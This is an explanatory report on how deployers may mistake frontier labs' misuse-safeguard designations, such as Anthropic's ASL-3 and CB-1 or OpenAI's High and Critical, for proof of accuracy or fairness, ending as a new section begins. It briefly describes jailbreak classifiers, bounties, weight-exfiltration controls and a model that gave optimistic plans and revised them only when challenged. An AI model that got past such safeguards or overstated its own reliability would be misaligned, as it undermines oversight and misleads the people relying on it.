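# When deployers take frontier labs' misuse safeguards as proof of accuracy or fairness

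## What do frontier labs' safety designations certify?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. In 2023 and 2024, all three published policies that tie the release of a model to how much it could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by making a biological weapon. Each policy describes in advance levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, or the lab can't rule out that it has, the lab adds protections and publishes a label, such as "ASL-3" at Anthropic or "High" at OpenAI. This report calls these labels safety designations.

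Some of the protections are misuse safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons. These make it harder to use a model for serious harm. Others are security controls that protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone would need them to run a copy of the model without the filters.

Most organisations that deploy these models do work unrelated to weapons. A hospital might use one to draft discharge letters, a bank to sort loan applications, and a law firm to look for precedents. These deployers need to know how often the output is right in their own field and whether the mistakes harm some people more than others. The designations measure neither. But a deployer could easily take a label with "safety" in its name, from the company that knows the model best, as an assurance about both, and might then skip its own checks.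 Credential drift is a descriptive name (not an established research term) for this kind of misreading, in which people treat a narrow credential as proof of something that wasn't tested. There is little direct evidence of how often deployers do this, but what the labs did to arrive at their labels is well documented.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that dates from September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the edition then in force, defines an ASL Standard as a set of technical and operational measures, so strictly speaking the number describes the protections rather than the model. In announcing the change, Anthropic said it had released all its previous models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous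 requests about weapons and defending the weights against opportunistic theft.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold for moving a model to the higher safety level as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic used proxy tasks that resemble steps in the process, such as acquiring a virus, and red-teaming sessions in which experts pushed the model for dangerous help. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved more modestly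 and did not come near the threshold.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it said it had not determined whether the model needed that standard. Its policy requires the higher standard whenever the company has not established that a model is far enough below a threshold, and also allows a stricter standard than the company is sure it needs. Anthropic called the activation a precautionary measure. It wanted the protections working before they became necessary, and wanted practice in running them. It might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that ASL-3 was unnecessary. The company had ruled out only that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level up.

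The label on Opus 4 therefore indicated an unresolved doubt about weapons. Publishing the label was sensible, but it is a poor basis for inferring anything about discharge letters.

The main new protection was a set of real-time classifiers, language models that scan what users type and what Opus 4 produces and cut off a narrow class of weapons-related content. To build them, Anthropic sorted the uses of its models into those that were prohibited, those that could be legitimate but come close to the threat, and those that were plainly permissible. It then trained the classifiers on artificial examples of each. Their main target was the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's restraints. Anthropic did not try to stop users from getting a single commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, because the experts it consulted saw most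 of the danger in long projects with repeated help. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold applied to all four kinds.

Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower monitoring of past traffic, a bounty for reports of universal jailbreaks, and a process for patching new ones within days to weeks. It could exempt organisations from some of the blocking if their legitimate work came close to what the classifiers block, after checking that they were genuine, had basic security and had followed its usage policy.

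More than 100 security controls protected the weights. One of the less common ones limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, stealing them would take long enough that somebody should notice. The controls are meant to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing. In the same month, the company amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

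The process produced a label and a published report, from which a deployer can learn that Anthropic could not rule out a particular danger and what it did in response. The classifiers sometimes block harmless requests by mistake, which is the only way the protections affect ordinary work. Anthropic expected these mistakes to affect a narrow range of traffic, which might include a toxicology service's requests but probably not a mortgage desk's.

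### The Anthropic scheme in December 2026

Anthropic still issues ASL labels, but only in part. In February 2026 it released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite (Anthropic, 2026), which it has amended several times since. Under the old policy, the company committed itself to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The July 2026 edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models.

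The rewrite changed what an ASL is for. Anthropic found it too rigid to list in advance the controls that future models would need, so it now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make for safety. Anthropic still uses "ASL" as a name for protections already in place on existing models. In 2023 the term had referred to models as well as safeguards, but Anthropic restricted it to safeguards in October 2024.

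Dangerous capabilities now have their own labels. A model counts as CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It counts as CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. The threshold included radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025 but no longer does.

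The label "ASL-3 protections" covers at least two sets of safeguards, and some models have the safeguards without the label. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives the label to both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September 2026. Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards than Opus 5, restricting research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as CB-1, but it describes the protections on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as the ones it used for Opus 5, with no ASL number.

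Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report published with their release, shows most clearly how the company arrives at CB-1. Two long virology tasks required the complete design of a process for acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On a virology exam with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, meeting every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic intends to drop that test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work in a living cell. Specialists also worked with the model and rated how much it helped on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, and one chemist gave it 0.

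Anthropic concluded that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it would treat Mythos 5.1 as if it did. Treating a model this way was a precaution in 2025 and is now normal practice.

Much of this testing used a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the training that makes it refuse. That is the right choice for finding out the worst a model could do, but it means that many of the scores describe a version that hospitals and banks won't use.

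Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 largely because it was unreliable. Reviewers documented order-of-magnitude scaling errors and found that some figures for yields and doses were guesses. The model also offered optimistic plans and revised them only when somebody objected. Users who didn't know how to challenge it caught fewer of the errors and tended to carry them forward. These faults lowered the model's assessed risk, since a more dependable model would have been more dangerous. A deployer who knew only that Mythos 5.1 had stayed below the CB-2 threshold would not know that bad dose figures were part of the reason.

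These decisions involve a fair amount of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the November 2026 models, agreed that the newer Mythos does not reach CB-2 but described marginal assessments of this kind as "a function of vibes", and asked what score would have triggered the threshold. No outside body awards the label, so a designation is a lab's published judgement of its own product, and "certify" overstates it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The policy requires outside review only in certain cases, chiefly when a report on a very capable model has heavy redactions. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions are right.

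### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels: High, for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion risks from the framework to its other policies.

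The measures that a capability level triggers depend on the category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary on a discussion forum, High capability in biology and chemistry leads to security controls and, for models that outsiders can use, misuse safeguards, while High capability in self-improvement leads only to security controls. Someone who knows that a model is rated High, but not in which category, therefore can't tell whether it has misuse safeguards.

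OpenAI first designated a model Critical, its top level, in 2026. Its earlier models had gone no higher than High. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra, and that government agencies would be among the testers. A model is Critical in this category if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met this definition, and it designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*. The scheme may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new framework was on the way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still has separate assessments for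 High and Critical capability.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. In the September 2025 version, they cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, and, in a more exploratory way, models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a threshold, DeepMind tightens the security of its weights. Before releasing the model externally, DeepMind also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

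| Designation | What triggers it | What follows | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections: classifiers, vetted exemptions, jailbreak bounties, weight security | Accuracy in a deployer's field; error rates by group |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Ability to replace rare experts in developing new weapons | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses | The same |
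| OpenAI: High | Ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm | Security controls; misuse safeguards in some categories | The same, and persuasion |
| OpenAI: Critical | Ability to open new pathways to severe harm | Stronger safeguards, during development as well as at release | The same, and persuasion |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | Ability that could cause severe harm without countermeasures | Tighter weight security; a safety case before outside release | Accuracy in a deployer's field; error rates by group |

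The last column hardly varies, though labs can still measure accuracy and bias elsewhere. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, has sections on political bias, factual hallucination, healthcare questions and legal work. These are separate from the assessment of CB-1 and CB-2, and neither threshold depends on them. If a model's answers to doctors got somewhat worse from one version to the next, its designation could stay the same.

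### Why a higher level is not a better grade

In 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories have used for decades when handling germs. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with higher levels for more dangerous germs and stricter containment. At level 4, staff work with agents such as the Ebola virus in sealed rooms, often wearing pressurised suits. A higher level doesn't mean that a laboratory would measure cholesterol more accurately. A separate set of American rules, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, governs the accuracy of clinical laboratories' results.

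AI designations also rise with potential danger. A move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 means the lab thinks the model may be more dangerous and has applied stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply to use it. Because the underlying model is the same, Fable's stronger safeguards are not evidence that it gives better answers. The two differ in the fields the safeguards cover, where Fable's extra filtering stops some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for the 5.1 pair that Fable's classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses.

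The comparison with biosafety is weak in two ways. First, public agencies publish the guidance for biology laboratories, whereas an AI lab writes its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. Second, a deadly virus is no more useful than a mild one, but a model that knows enough virology to be dangerous probably knows a good deal of other biology too, so a high designation may be a rough sign of general ability. Whether a model with a high designation also makes fewer mistakes in a deployer's own work has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the definition of the threshold.

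### Accuracy, reliability and fairness

People use these three words loosely, and part of the trouble with "safe" is that it can seem to include all of them.

Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct on a fixed set of tasks. Domain reliability, a stricter standard, is how often the outputs are both correct and complete on the tasks of a given field, under the conditions in which people in that field use the model. Fairness concerns whether errors or decisions fall unequally on different groups. It has no single measure, so anyone making a claim about it has to specify which measure they mean.

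An invented example shows how accuracy, fairness and reliability differ. Suppose a clinic tests a model on 1,000 typed referral letters, and the model assigns 950 of them to the right specialist, an accuracy of 95%. Of these letters, 900 concern patients who speak the local language well, and the model gets 27 of them (3%) wrong. The other 100 concern patients who needed an interpreter, and the model gets 23 of them (23%) wrong. If fairness is measured by the gap in error rates between the groups, the model does badly. When the clinic starts using the model, half the letters arrive as blurred scans with pages missing, and the model routes only 80% of them correctly, so the trial figure, though correct, did not measure the model's reliability in the clinic.

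A classifier that blocks questions about using pathogens as weapons would change none of these numbers, except in the rare case that it blocked a letter by mistake.

Even the accuracy and fairness tests that labs publish need careful reading. In its summary for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor but also gave slightly more wrong answers. Both are possible because a model can also decline to answer. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% for even-handedness when developers access it directly, meaning it gave answers of similar depth and quality to paired requests from opposite political sides. This score covers only one kind of fairness, so it doesn't show whether the model would be fair to the patients who needed an interpreter.

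### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of safety work. Traditional safety engineering is downstream and assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather it will meet. Work on frontier models is mostly upstream and deals with things that don't depend on a particular application, such as whether a model could evade human control or would explain how to build a bomb. The designations of all three labs concern upstream safety.

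The discharge letters show why upstream work cannot answer the downstream question. A downstream analysis would start from a hazard, such as a letter that leaves out a patient's blood thinner. How often this happens depends on the model, the state of the records, the hospital's instructions and the length of the stay. Whether an omission hurts anyone depends on whether a doctor reads the letter before signing it, how tired the doctor is, and whether a pharmacist checks it against the prescription. Most of these facts are about the hospital, so Anthropic didn't have them when it tested the model and could not have learned them from more testing of the same kind. The same model, under the same designation, could be part of a safe system at one hospital and a dangerous one at another.

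The two kinds of work also target different failures. Testers of misuse safeguards assume an adversary who is determined to get forbidden help, and the safeguard succeeds if that person gives up. The missing blood thinner is a failure that needs no adversary, since everyone involved wanted a correct letter.

McDermid, Jia and Habli think that knowledge of what frontier models can and can't do could feed into downstream analysis, for example when somebody adapts a language model to plan voyages for autonomous ships. Some of what labs publish could help deployers in this way. In weapons testing, users without expertise carried Mythos 5.1's errors forward. A hospital deciding who should check the letters might well take that finding as a reason not to leave the job to its newest member of staff.

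## Why might a deployer read a misuse safeguard as a sign of reliability?

Anthropic added filters to a model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Hardly anyone would accept those filters as evidence that the model writes accurate discharge letters if the argument were written out. But people rarely write out their inferences, and there are at least five ordinary ways to reach that conclusion without noticing the gap. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have demonstrated parts of some of them in other settings, but they are still only plausible explanations of what AI deployers do.

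### One word for two properties

People use "safe" both for things that are hard to misuse and for things that seldom go wrong in ordinary use, and a reader can easily assume the sense they care about. A medicine bottle with a child-resistant cap is safe in the first sense even if it contains the wrong pills.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake the jingle fallacy. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, defines it as the assumption that measures with the same name must measure the same thing. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* reports that two widely used tests, both called "reading comprehension", correlated at only 0.21 in one group of readers and 0.15 in another, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. A school could therefore infer little about a pupil's score on one test from their score on the other.

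AI publications use the word "safety" in different ways. Nvidia's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) counts bias and hallucination (confident false statements) as safety problems and misuse as a security problem. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the *International AI Safety Report* counts preventing malicious use as safety. A buyer who uses Nvidia's definition would expect a model with a high "AI Safety Level" to hallucinate less.

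Even tests within the same branch of safety often disagree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 standard tests, grouped the tests by what they were supposed to measure, and compared how each test ranked the models. Tests of knowledge mostly agreed with each other, as did tests of reasoning. Tests of bias often didn't, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Bias may be several largely unrelated things, so the researchers don't conclude that the tests are bad.

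BBQ tests models for bias with questions about ambiguous social situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't separate the two. They also found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy followed their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. So a hospital that doesn't rely on a "safety" label and looks for a "bias" result instead could still mistake better reasoning for less bias.

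All this shows that the words are ambiguous, but these studies didn't test whether the ambiguity is what misleads buyers.

### Security under the name of safety

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that labs have misnamed their measures. The argument starts from standard definitions of safety and security. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international engineering standard, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where what is tolerable is determined by society's values. Computer scientists commonly treat security as the enforcement of a policy that separates what a system may do from what it may not.

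Singhal draws three contrasts between safety and security from this. Society sets the standard for safety, while a system's owner writes its security policy. Safety is a property of the whole system, including the people in it, while security mechanisms guard a boundary, often around one component. Safety work can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, but defence against an adversary who keeps adapting has no natural end. Singhal finds that the labs' frameworks look like security on all three counts. The developer picks the thresholds, tests the model, and decides when the safeguards are good enough.

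The "conscience fallacy" in the title is the belief that a system is safe because somebody has installed a conscience in its most visible part. Singhal warns that this belief gives false assurance, since a model has access only to its input and can't establish a deployer's purpose or what other software does with its output.

The description fits the protections on Claude Opus 4 fairly well, including the exemptions for vetted organisations, which work much like staff keys. But the argument depends heavily on its definitions. Someone who uses "safety" as the *International AI Safety Report* does can accept every fact in the paper and still call these protections "safety". Singhal concedes that the claim is about definition, and leaves open how well the measures work. The contrast in scope is also less clear-cut than the other two, because labs do consider deployment to some extent, as Google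 DeepMind does in its safety cases. Singhal answers that the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. This is true, but it supports the contrast about who sets the standard, not the one about scope.

The larger gap for deployers is that Singhal has no data on buyers. The paper also deals with harm from the whole system, not accuracy or fairness, so readers have to extend its argument to those themselves. A better name may not fix the problem either. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but a hospital might be just as impressed by a label reading "AI Security Level 3" as by one reading "AI Safety Level 3".

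### Numbers that look like grades

Hotels and crash-tested cars get star ratings, and more stars are better. A buyer used to such ratings might well read ASL-3 as an improvement on ASL-2. Public AI tests, whose scores the same buyer may see around the same time as an ASL number, encourage this habit. HELM Safety, for example, averages the results of five tests into a single score, where higher is better. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), that score is "commonly read as a measurement of model safety".

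"AI Safety Level 3" is probably misleading because it combines a number with the word "safety," so a higher level sounds better. People don't always read higher numbers that way, since they know a Category 5 hurricane is worse than a Category 1. OpenAI's labels have a different weakness, which is that "High capability" sounds like praise.

Craig Jones, chief security officer at the security company Ontinue, thinks business buyers take the labels as praise. In DRJ's *Decoding Anthropic's Era of Fear Marketing*, he argues that when buyers read about tests for dangerous abilities, they see "a tool so powerful it must be seriously useful". The article is one informed observer's opinion, offered without data, and his employer sells security services. It also describes a slightly different error, in which the buyer understands that the label is about danger and infers that the tool is powerful,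 which is not the same as reliable. Buyers could plausibly make either error.

### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency of a general impression to colour judgements of particular traits. The classic finding comes from the psychologist Edward Thorndike. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, gives some of his figures for 137 aviation cadets whom one judge had rated on an army scale. Ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with ratings for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Some of these traits may really go together, but it seems unlikely that intelligence and physique are so closely related. The judge had probably formed a general view of each man and let it influence every rating.

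The halo effect also applies to companies. Chernev and Blair (2015), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, gave 56 people on an executive course the same red wine and told half of them that the winery donated 10% of its sales revenue to the American Heart Association. Those told about the donations rated the taste at 5.07 on average on a nine-point scale, and the others at 4.36. This is close to the mistake of reading a misuse safeguard as a sign of reliability, because giving to a heart charity has nothing to do with how wine tastes. The ratings differed even though the participants could taste the wine for themselves. The sample was small, but the effect appeared again in larger online experiments with a hair-loss treatment and a tooth whitener.

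The effect also had limits. People who said they knew a lot about wine showed no halo. In the tooth-whitener experiment, donations improved ratings when people heard about them from an independent organisation, but had no measurable effect when the news came from the company's own advertisement. Labs announce their own designations, which ought to weaken any halo. But a hospital manager usually knows little about language models, and may hear of the designation from a software supplier or a newspaper.

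Experiments with AI labels have given mixed results. In the three studies of *Beyond Black Boxes*, a simple certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) found that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about the model's performance were harder to ease, which is some evidence against a strong halo effect.

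A warning about one trait can also change how people judge another. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A warning about the flattery lowered their trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. Both effects are very small, and the drop in trust in its performance may be justified, since a chatbot that flatters people probably does give worse advice.

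Almost all of these participants judged a product quickly, for themselves, and without having to answer to colleagues. *The Role of Negative Perfectionism and the Relationship between Critical Thinking*, a study of corporate managers, cites earlier research in which the halo effect shrank when people thought slowly and systematically. A purchasing committee with a scoring sheet should therefore be less prone to the effect than these participants were, but it may not be if the sheet has a line for "AI safety" and none for accuracy on the hospital's own records.

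### Checking is expensive and the label is free

Reading a model's safeguard designation takes a minute, but testing the model takes much longer. If a hospital tested a model on 1,000 old discharge letters and a doctor needed five minutes to check each one, the checking alone would take 83 hours of the doctor's time. The hospital would also have to deal with permissions, patient privacy and the next version of the model.

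Computing often costs less than human judging when testing a model. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models using about 1,050 hours on high-end Nvidia H200 chips, which a large company could easily afford. But they kept the job manageable by leaving out every test that required a human to judge the answers, and a test of discharge letters would require that.

Buyers who can't judge quality have to rely on the signals sellers choose to send. Economists call the result a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created a small one for an experiment in *When Life Gives You AI*. Participants did tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. A system's quality depended on its accuracy score and its data quality score. Some participants saw neither score, and some saw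 only the accuracy score.

Seeing only a system's accuracy helped participants avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling in the number on offer. So people do use a partial signal, and here they were right to, because accuracy was half of what made a system good. A weapons-related designation is a different sort of signal, and the experiment didn't test whether people would also use an irrelevant one. But even participants who saw both scores handed only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around a fifth of what they could have earned. If buyers are generally this wary, some will discount a safety label rather than read too much into it.

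Paperwork is a likelier source of a buyer's confidence than the cost of testing. Jones notes that risk and compliance teams want documented evidence before they sign a contract, and a designation comes with a long document. Cost explains why a buyer might skip a test, but a buyer who skips it can remain unsure.

### Qualifiers that drop out on the way

A hospital rarely deals with a frontier lab directly. It buys from a software vendor, which may rent the model through a cloud company, and the lab's claim about its safeguards could change as it passes between them. In an invented example, the lab announces that it has applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it can't rule out that the model would help with certain weapons. The cloud company's catalogue lists the model as "released under ASL-3", and the vendor's brochure mentions "a model with some of the strictest safety protections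 in the industry". Somebody at the hospital then ticks "supplier has assessed AI safety" on the purchasing form.

Each writer in this chain shortened the claim for a reader with less time. Nobody lied, but the final version omits the words about weapons.

Sellers also have reasons to shorten explanations in their own favour. Erlei and colleagues cite research from other markets in which sellers disclosed selectively, buried bad news or made products look complicated. This makes the chain believable for AI, but the steps in that chain are conjecture. A vendor may also drop details because it thinks this helps the customer. Some of the people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

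### How far a label should move a buyer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much these mistakes could matter. In its simplest form it uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how much more probable the designation is if the model meets the buyer's accuracy target than if it doesn't.

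Suppose a buyer thinks the model is 60% likely to meet the target, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the label is equally common among models that meet the target and models that miss it, the buyer should still think 60%. A buyer who treats the label as three times as common among models that meet the target multiplies the odds by 3 and gets 4.5, or about 82%. If the label is actually 1.2 times as common among those models, the odds should be 1.8, or about 64%.

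A hospital that runs a trial whenever it is less than 80% sure the model is good enough would run one at 64% and skip it at 82%. At 82%, its estimate of the chance that the model falls short would have dropped from 40% to 18%, with no new information about discharge letters.

Two things push the true ratio towards 1. If every model on the shortlist carries the label, it can't help the buyer choose among them. The buyer's 60% may also already reflect that the model comes from a leading lab. In that case the label partly repeats information the buyer has already counted, and counting it again would be a mistake even if leading labs do make more accurate models.

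### The case for trusting a careful lab

A deployer could reply that the label is evidence about the lab, because a company that spends months testing for an unlikely danger and delays a release to add protections is probably careful about other things too. People reason this way about builders and dentists, often correctly.

*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview scores, distinguishes valid halos from invalid ones. A halo is valid when a general impression predicts the particular trait being judged, and removing it can then make judgements worse. In the paper's example of an invalid halo, people who looked at photographs of students expected the attractive ones to do better academically, but attractiveness did not correlate with the students' results.

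A deployer can reasonably treat a misuse-safeguard label as a sign of reliability only if the label separates careful labs from careless ones. It becomes less useful for this as more labs adopt similar schemes. California now requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, so having one no longer shows that a lab is unusually conscientious. Labs that take care over weapons risks must also take care over ordinary accuracy. That could happen if both kinds of care come from the same habits and managers, but it may not if different teams do the work or if the two compete for the same staff and time. Finally, the lab's care has to extend to the deployer's task, and a lab that has never seen a hospital's records is limited in how well it can prepare its model to handle them.

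Even when the connections are real, the evidence gets weaker at each step. Suppose half of all models come from careful labs, which put the label on 90% of them, and half from careless labs, which put it on 60%. Suppose also that 70% of the careful labs' models and 50% of the careless labs' models meet the hospital's target, and that within each group the label has no further connection with accuracy. Out of 1,000 models, 600 meet the target, the same 60% as before. The label is on 750 models, and 465 of those, or 62%, meet the target. These figures are invented and fairly generous to the deployer, yet seeing the label raises the probability that a model meets the target by only two percentage points. If the deployer knew that the lab was careful, the probability would be 70%. For 82% to be justified, careful labs' models would have to meet the target at least 82% of the time.

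A deployer might also infer reliability from the general ability that a high designation may roughly indicate. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores on many safety tests rose with models' overall capability, but a designation isn't a score of that kind.

A deployer who wants evidence that a lab is careful would do better to read the report behind the label. Anthropic published Mythos 5.1's guessed doses, which is a fairly good sign that the company is careful but a weaker sign that the doses are accurate.

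## What evidence is there that deployers make this mistake?

An ordinary web search in English turns up several published texts that misread a safety designation, but no purchase or approval that rested on a misreading and no harm that followed from one. The texts are the weakest of these three kinds of evidence. Harm would be the strongest, for instance an injury to a patient whose discharge letter nobody checked because the model was "ASL-3". The search could have missed such cases. Hospitals and banks seldom publish the memos in which they approve software, a web search reaches few court records, and the filings in a lawsuit over a bad letter might never mention the label that had reassured the buyer. For now, there isn't enough evidence to say that deployers often make this mistake.

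### Netsmart's clinical levels

Netsmart sells software to healthcare providers. In August 2025 its chief operating officer, Tom Herzog, recommended in *AI Safety in Healthcare* that these customers use AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to sort AI tools by autonomy and risk. He puts note-taking assistants at ASL 2–3 because they can misrepresent a patient's tone or intent. He puts software that scores a patient's risk of relapse or readmission at ASL 3–4, and warns about misclassification, biased data and staff who rely on it too much. Chatbots that patients use directly are at ASL 4–5, because a patient might mistake one for a real presence and come to depend on it.

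These are sensible worries about clinical software, but Anthropic designed ASL-3 to guard against catastrophic misuse and the theft of model weights. Herzog's scheme might require ASL-4 for a program that predicts relapses, though Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-4 even for Claude Opus 4.

Herzog seems more likely to have misread the scale, or perhaps picked up a misreading second-hand, than to have borrowed it knowingly. Herzog never mentions adapting it, doesn't name Anthropic or refer to weapons in the body of the post, and lists the levels beside standards from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Coalition for Health AI. Some of the wording is consistent with deliberate borrowing, since the title refers to "applying" the framework and Herzog writes that healthcare tools "might be evaluated" with it. Either way, a clinic manager who first heard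 of ASL from Netsmart would think that ASL-3 has to do with clinical notes.

Still, the post does not make the full mistake. Herzog's levels rise with risk, as Anthropic's do, and Herzog wants clinicians to review the notes and humans to review the risk scores. A clinic that followed this advice would check these outputs more. The mistake could come later, if the clinic's manager read that a model has ASL-3 protections and concluded that somebody had vetted it for note-taking.

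A bigger worry is Herzog's statement that every AI feature Netsmart develops is grounded in alignment with Anthropic's ASL framework. It is hard to see what a relapse score would have to do to align with that framework's requirements, but to a customer the statement sounds like a credential. The post offers little evidence on whether a lab's label misled Netsmart itself as a buyer, since Herzog doesn't mention using a frontier model and writes that the company builds AI across its own platform instead of layering tools from third parties.

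### Diagnosis as an example of ASL-3

SoftwareSeni comes closer to the full mistake in a guide for companies choosing between Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The guide correctly attributes the levels to Anthropic, describes ASL-1 as posing no meaningful catastrophic risk, and connects ASL-3 and above with a growing potential for misuse. But it then suggests that ASL-2 might be a customer-service chatbot, and that ASL-3 would involve autonomous decisions in high-stakes settings, such as "medical diagnosis support or financial risk assessment where errors could cause direct harm".

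SoftwareSeni replaces "misuse" with "errors" from one paragraph to the next. It then concludes that companies in healthcare and finance need to work out which safety level applies to them, and that systems making high-stakes decisions about people need the higher tiers. A hospital that took this literally in mid-2025 would have picked Claude Opus 4 over Claude Sonnet 4 for diagnosis support, because Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 had only ASL-2. Opus 4 may well have been better at diagnosis, since it was the more capable model, but its ASL-3 label came from weapons-related tests.

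SoftwareSeni also tells buyers not to take a vendor's word, to run realistic scenarios during a trial, and to check for model bias. This advice would undo much of the damage if the trial measured errors, but its purpose is to find out whether the buyer gets adequate explanations and audit trails. A model could supply both and still get the diagnosis wrong.

### A label read as protection for client secrets

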